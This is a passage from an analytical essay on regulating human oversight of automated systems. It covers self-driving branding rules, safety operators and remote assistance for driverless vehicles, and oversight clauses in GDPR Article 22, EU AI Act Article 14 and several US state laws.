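Tesla changed the system's name from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in October 2026, while it sought approval in more countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Its American site kept the old name. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version of the system in April and stated that a car using it "is not self-driving".

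TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* says in its headline that "legislators" forced the name change, but the article describes a less formal process. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to change it, according to the European Transport Safety Council. Companies that need an official's approval sometimes change a product's name without being specifically ordered to.

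Britain's law goes further, though it is not yet fully in force. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it a crime to use them in marketing any other vehicle. A separate offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words it uses. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to protect, and plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

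The offence based on a list of words is easy to apply, but a company can avoid it by inventing a new word. The general ban on confusing marketing covers the new word, but somebody has to prove that it is likely to confuse people. Surveys like the one by IIHS would be obvious evidence, provided they compare names and use a proper sample.

The British Act also regulates the other two targets, performance and the human. It requires ministers to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is in control. This protection comes close to a statutory remedy for the moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped an operator like Vasquez, whose job was to supervise an unfinished system.

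American safety regulators have also acted on the design of the cars, which these rules do not change. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after regulators found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Transport Topics reported in December 2025 that an investigation into whether the recall's software update worked was still open. Electrek describes another investigation, of 2.88 million Teslas, that covers cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Even a driver who knows that the system needs supervision may fail to stop it in time.

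It remains unclear how much the name rules improve safety. The AAA experiment makes a benefit plausible, but it changed more than the name. Europe now offers a natural test, because owners there will see a new name on a system with the same basic function. If they begin to watch the road more closely and their software hasn't changed, the new name probably helped.

### A person in the truck

Bills on driverless trucks mostly set rules for the human operator. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained safety operator in self-driving vehicles heavier than 10,001 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law already gave regulators enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

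The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, argued that keeping a person on board would protect both safety and jobs. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so a software error that would cause minor damage in a car could kill several people in a truck. A person on board can also notice a shifting load, deal with the police or help at a crash. The union said openly that it wanted to protect a large source of well-paid work for people without a degree. That is a legitimate aim for a law, but a legislature that shares it should judge the bill partly as employment policy.

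Developers replied that software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and that requiring an operator would amount to a ban. Much of the commercial case for a driverless truck is that it saves a wage and can keep going when a driver would have to rest, and an operator on board would remove both advantages. The objection to requiring an operator is therefore strong on cost, but the safety argument depends on how the software performs, and developers hold most of the data.

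Research on supervisors supports the union's case less than the union might expect, because a safety operator's attention would probably decline as the trucks improved. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for removing its second operator. Operators seem to help when they work short shifts, have a specific task and are monitored by a camera that checks their attention. A law that requires only that someone be present could leave a tired employee to take the blame for a crash.

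A person in the driver's seat may not be supervising the vehicle. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat, but said that the observer would not operate the vehicle. Readers could wrongly conclude from a photograph of the cab that a human was in control, or from a headline about a "driverless truck" that the cab was empty.

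Old rules can unintentionally require a human. American truck drivers must put out warning triangles after stopping on a highway, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Developers of driverless trucks asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The dispute shows why it is useful to state a rule's purpose, in this case warning approaching traffic, and then test whether the lights serve it as well as the triangles.

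California's regulators have moved towards that approach. In April 2025 the DMV proposed letting companies test heavy self-driving trucks first with a safety driver and later without one, with 500,000 test miles required at each stage. The requirement for a human would therefore be removed as evidence accumulates. Mileage is a crude measure, since half a million miles on an empty desert road are weak evidence of how a truck would perform in a port, but it does give regulators a test that a company could fail. At the federal level, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, a House bill introduced in July 2025, would let Level 4 and 5 trucks cross state lines with nobody on board, regardless of state rules.

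### "Driverless" cars with staff

Robotaxis have no one at the wheel, but employees can assist them remotely. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a situation, it may send a question to an employee, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, while the software still steers and brakes. The employee in Michigan who gave the car directions after the collision in Santa Monica had this role.

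"Driverless" omits the employee who assists the car remotely, and "remotely controlled" misdescribes that employee's job. A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection, has to react to hazards such as a child in the road, and would be directly responsible for avoiding a crash. A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer while the car waits. Bad advice from an assistant can cause a crash, but the assistant usually can't prevent one that is about to happen.

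Robotaxis from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned, could look almost autonomous or barely functional depending on which figure was used. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both figures can be right, because a car averaging 12 mph covers 2.5 to 5 miles in about 12 to 25 minutes, and 3 percent of that is 20 to 45 seconds of help. To judge how much the cars relied on people, a reader needs both figures and an account of what the workers did.

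Remote help can run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met large numbers of dead traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm. So many requests arrived together that answers were delayed, and stopped cars blocked streets. In Baum and Laux's terms, the workers were a gate for those decisions. A rule requiring human approval more often would have made the delays worse.

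The British Act handles the distinction well. It counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This applies wherever that person sits, so a car with a remote driver would not qualify, but one whose software occasionally sends a person a question could.

California's rules apply to the remote staff and the car together, but concentrate on what the staff must be able to do. Companies that test cars without a driver must have a communication link between the car and a remote operator. A law that took effect in July 2026 also requires a way for emergency workers to speak to a person, and lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV, since there is no driver to ticket. The value of these rules depends on staffing, because a firefighter whose hose lies in front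 of a stopped robotaxi needs an answer within seconds.

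## Human oversight clauses in laws on automated decisions: reading the texts

Laws on driverless vehicles can require a radio link or a safety driver, but software that scores loan applicants has no such controls. For automated decisions about people, lawmakers have mostly required a person to take part in the decision or to supervise the software. These clauses are short, and how much they protect people depends on words such as "solely", "meaningful" and "effectively".

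### Forty-one policies

The best-known critique of these clauses is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). It concerns decisions by public bodies, such as who gets benefits, which families to investigate for child neglect, and which defendants to hold before trial.

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic articles and news stories. He also collected manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American risk score, one for criminal courts and one for child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Of the documents he found, 41 discussed how people should use or oversee the algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about the risk scores. He sorted them by the main principle each one emphasised.

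| Requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | GDPR Article 22 |
| Preserve human discretion | 14, of which 10 concern the risk scores | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, of which 5 are guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

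The counts describe only Green's collection, which was not a random sample of the world's laws. The three types are still easy to recognise because drafters borrow from each other and repeat the same key words.

Green's first conclusion is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions doesn't affect most controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Twelve of the laws let people request a human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed.

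Human discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently detain defendants whose risk scores favor release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Human input usually counts as "meaningful" only if the reviewer can override the software, understands it and considers other information. Most judges can already override it. Green finds the other two conditions hard to meet, because explanations often don't help and automation bias persists even after training.

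On average, the experiments on supervisors mostly support Green, but "cannot" is too strong. The clinicians who read knee scans with software did better than the software alone, and Green cites a study in which Allegheny staff overrode many of their tool's errors. He also accepts that better design may help, such as requiring reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. The evidence supports a more modest rule that an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers help until it has measured their effect.

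### A false sense of security

Green's second conclusion is that oversight clauses make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias, so it required a list of warnings with the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

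Green finds this contradictory, since a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing must change some sentences. This objection goes slightly too far, because a score could properly affect one defendant's sentence even if it made no difference to another's. His stronger criticism is that the court doubted the tool but relied on judges to catch its errors, although judges often override such scores in harmful ways.

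Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who described the case as "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Like the Uber operator in Tempe, the officers had made mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

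The Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the output as merely a "second opinion" for a human to review.

In these cases officials used a human's presence as a defence, but the cases don't show that the agencies would have given up the software without it. The experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions gives Green's conclusion some support, but he has no count of systems that were adopted partly because of an oversight clause.

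### Justify the system first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system before using it. He does not want to abolish human oversight or ban all government algorithms.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It has to show that the use should not be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must be open to inspection and have passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, with stricter tests where mistakes do more harm.

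| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The software mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with software only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with software only if research shows a benefit | People decide without it |

If people and software will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then run experiments with the staff who will use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

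In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies he suggests "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them. The two procedures give the public very different powers, because a council can refuse approval, while under notice and comment the agency itself decides. A court may still overturn a rule if the agency ignored the comments.

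The main attraction of Green's plan is that the people who choose a system have to answer the hard questions before it has harmed anyone. But a small town may be unable to run the experiments. Delay can also do harm if the existing human process is worse than the software, and nobody has to justify that process in a report, even if the officials are biased. A council might reject a good system because of an alarming headline, or approve one that harms a minority. People will also disagree about how much discretion a decision needs, since a bail decision can be seen as a forecast of who will be arrested again or as a moral judgement about someone's liberty.

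### "Solely" and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Read literally, the article would let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" before each refusal.

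Regulators have rejected that reading. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the British regulator's guidance, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Parliament later adopted a similar test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", but the act also loosened the restrictions on most decisions that don't use sensitive data.

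Courts have also examined whether human reviewers had a real role in the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's use of software to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied Article 22.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Involving a bank employee therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. How strongly the lender must rely on the score is still debatable.

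Green reports that guidance from some regulators may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers almost always agree with the software. But reviewers may also agree because the software is usually right. If it is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides it once in 100 cases. A reviewer who overrides every tenth case at random looks much more independent, but most of those changes would be wrong. An inspector needs to know which decisions the reviewer changed and whether those changes were right.

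Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop this change, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft added a recital, an explanatory note without the force of an article, that restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

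The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The 2016 wording stays in force until the two agree.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the article. It lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

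1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Baum and Laux summarise the difference between the two laws as one of presence versus effectiveness. The test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human took part in the decision, while the test in Article 14 is whether a human could supervise it properly. Regulators and courts have narrowed this difference through their readings of Article 22, but Article 14 states the stronger duty explicitly.

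The bank's employee may have to do both jobs, approving each refusal and watching for faults in the software. Baum and Laux warn that someone who is part of a process may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest adding a second person who looks for patterns, such as a sudden rise in refusals for one group of applicants, instead of handling individual cases. Article 14 neither requires nor prevents this.

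One paragraph sets a much more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How well this works depends on how independent their judgments are. If each person wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches, only 9 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent (0.3 × 0.3), but 30 percent do when the same misleading pictures always fool both. The paragraph also allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match could do a great deal of harm, if two checks are considered disproportionate under the law.

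Article 14 contains some technical detail. It covers automation bias and the knowledge an overseer needs, as well as the stop button. But its only numerical requirement is the two-person rule. It doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, how many cases one person may handle, or how long each case should take. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign competent and trained people with enough authority. The experiments suggest that time, workload and feedback also matter, but the text covers these only in general phrases, such as the requirement that oversight be "commensurate with the risks".

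The second item on the list is also weaker than it looks, because providers need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is easier than enabling them to resist it. The professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment knew their software was biased, but it still influenced them.

### A checklist or a test

Someone has to decide whether a bank or hospital complies. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe how an auditor could work through a checklist, or researchers could test whether the overseers catch errors.

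They give sample checklist items for understanding, automation bias and the stop button. The table adds two similar items and shows what each could miss.

| Item an auditor could tick | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| The overseer has had training on the system's limits | The overseer can't recognise a case beyond those limits |
| The overseer has had a warning about automation bias | The overseer still accepts bad advice |
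| The screen explains each score | The explanation makes a wrong score more convincing |
| The overseer may override the software | Staff who do so fall behind on their targets |
| There is a stop button | Nobody notices the fault in time to press it |

Checklists take few resources to apply, and they would catch a company that had no training or no stop button. But a company could meet every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. Longer checklists would not necessarily solve this, because there is no natural limit to what they could include, from the overseer's qualifications to the maximum length of a shift.

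The alternative is to observe overseers as they monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs and correct them properly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and people who know how to run such studies. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and a software update or a change of staff may make it outdated.

Sample size is another difficulty. If an overseer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. A test of this size can identify an overseer who approves everything, but it can't show that one meets a standard of 80 percent. With 150 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 68 to 81 percent, but planting so many errors may make overseers more alert than usual.

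Some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, but fairness has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once. An overseer who corrects a score to make it fair under one definition may make it unfair under another.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. A clear checklist result can still be wrong, so it would be better to test the systems that could do the most harm even if their paperwork is perfect.

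Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as who received training, and that contracts will have to settle whether the human safeguard is real. But regulators could also ask for override records or the results of tests with planted errors. Bauer also reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who can't overturn its output.

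### The new dates

No one has to comply with Article 14 yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, with a later date for AI in regulated products. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those dates.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
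|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI as a safety component of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change also affects systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy scoring software in 2028 that was not designed for the human oversight Article 14 requires.

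The omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now only have to take measures to support it. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems is stricter.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Under the AI Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows "harmonised standards", which two European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

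Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint, since the delay does not settle what "effectively" means.

### A doctor, a manager and a police officer

Some American states have written narrower rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

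The law specifies the decision, the person who must make it and the information that person must consider. It lets insurers automate approvals, so human effort goes to the decisions where a mistake could leave a patient without care.

The new law doesn't set a minimum time for review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so such a practice would be hard to defend under the law. But a regulator would need the insurer's records to discover it.

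A similar California bill, SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. If an employer relied primarily on software, a human reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information too. This second rule would have covered cases where a person reviews the decision in name only, which a "solely" clause can miss. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

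The state's privacy regulator has since adopted rules that cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. They give people rights when software replaces human decision-making, but they don't require a human to decide. Software counts as replacing human decision-making unless a person can interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such software must comply by 1 January 2027.

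Washington State's facial recognition law, in force since July 2021, requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The law gives a basic definition of such review, though Green writes that none of the policies in his third group defines meaningful oversight. Reviewers must be trained and have the authority to alter the decision, but the definition does not exclude those who review carelessly.

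The Washington law also comes closer than most to Green's proposal. An agency has to publish a report on its planned use of facial recognition, hold public meetings and test the system under working conditions. Residents can comment on the plan but cannot reject it.

### The case for general wording

Defenders of clauses like Article 14 can argue that the wording is deliberately general. The article has to cover exam software, surgical robots and border checks. A rule requiring a stop button within every overseer's reach would suit a surgical robot but be pointless for exam software. Green himself accepts that many policies reasonably rely on standards whose meaning depends on context.

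Technology also changes faster than statutes. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it included no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add one. The oversight article needed much less change, and its list of five abilities is close to the one in the proposal. Similarly, Article 22 has predecessors dating back to the 1970s, and the court could still apply it to a modern credit score. If the drafters had listed the programs of their day, the list might not have covered SCHUFA's.

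Amending a statute is slow: the Digital Omnibus took several months just to move some dates. Technical standards are easier to revise, and engineers can help write them. The omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale, so that companies could fit their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must publish a voluntary template instead.

This is a good argument for leaving some details out of a statute, but it assumes that someone will supply them elsewhere, and nobody has yet done so for Article 14. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best. Small businesses may instead avoid useful software because they can't tell what the law requires. Courts can eventually fill the gap, but the SCHUFA ruling came more than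 five years after the GDPR began to apply, and it required an applicant willing to go to court.

The argument also applies to some details better than to others. A statute that prescribed a screen layout or a type of explanation would soon be out of date. California's insurance law specifies who decides and what they must consider, and neither depends on how the software works. A duty to measure how many errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn would last just as well. When Green did his survey, no policy required anyone to test how people and software performed together before the software was put to use.
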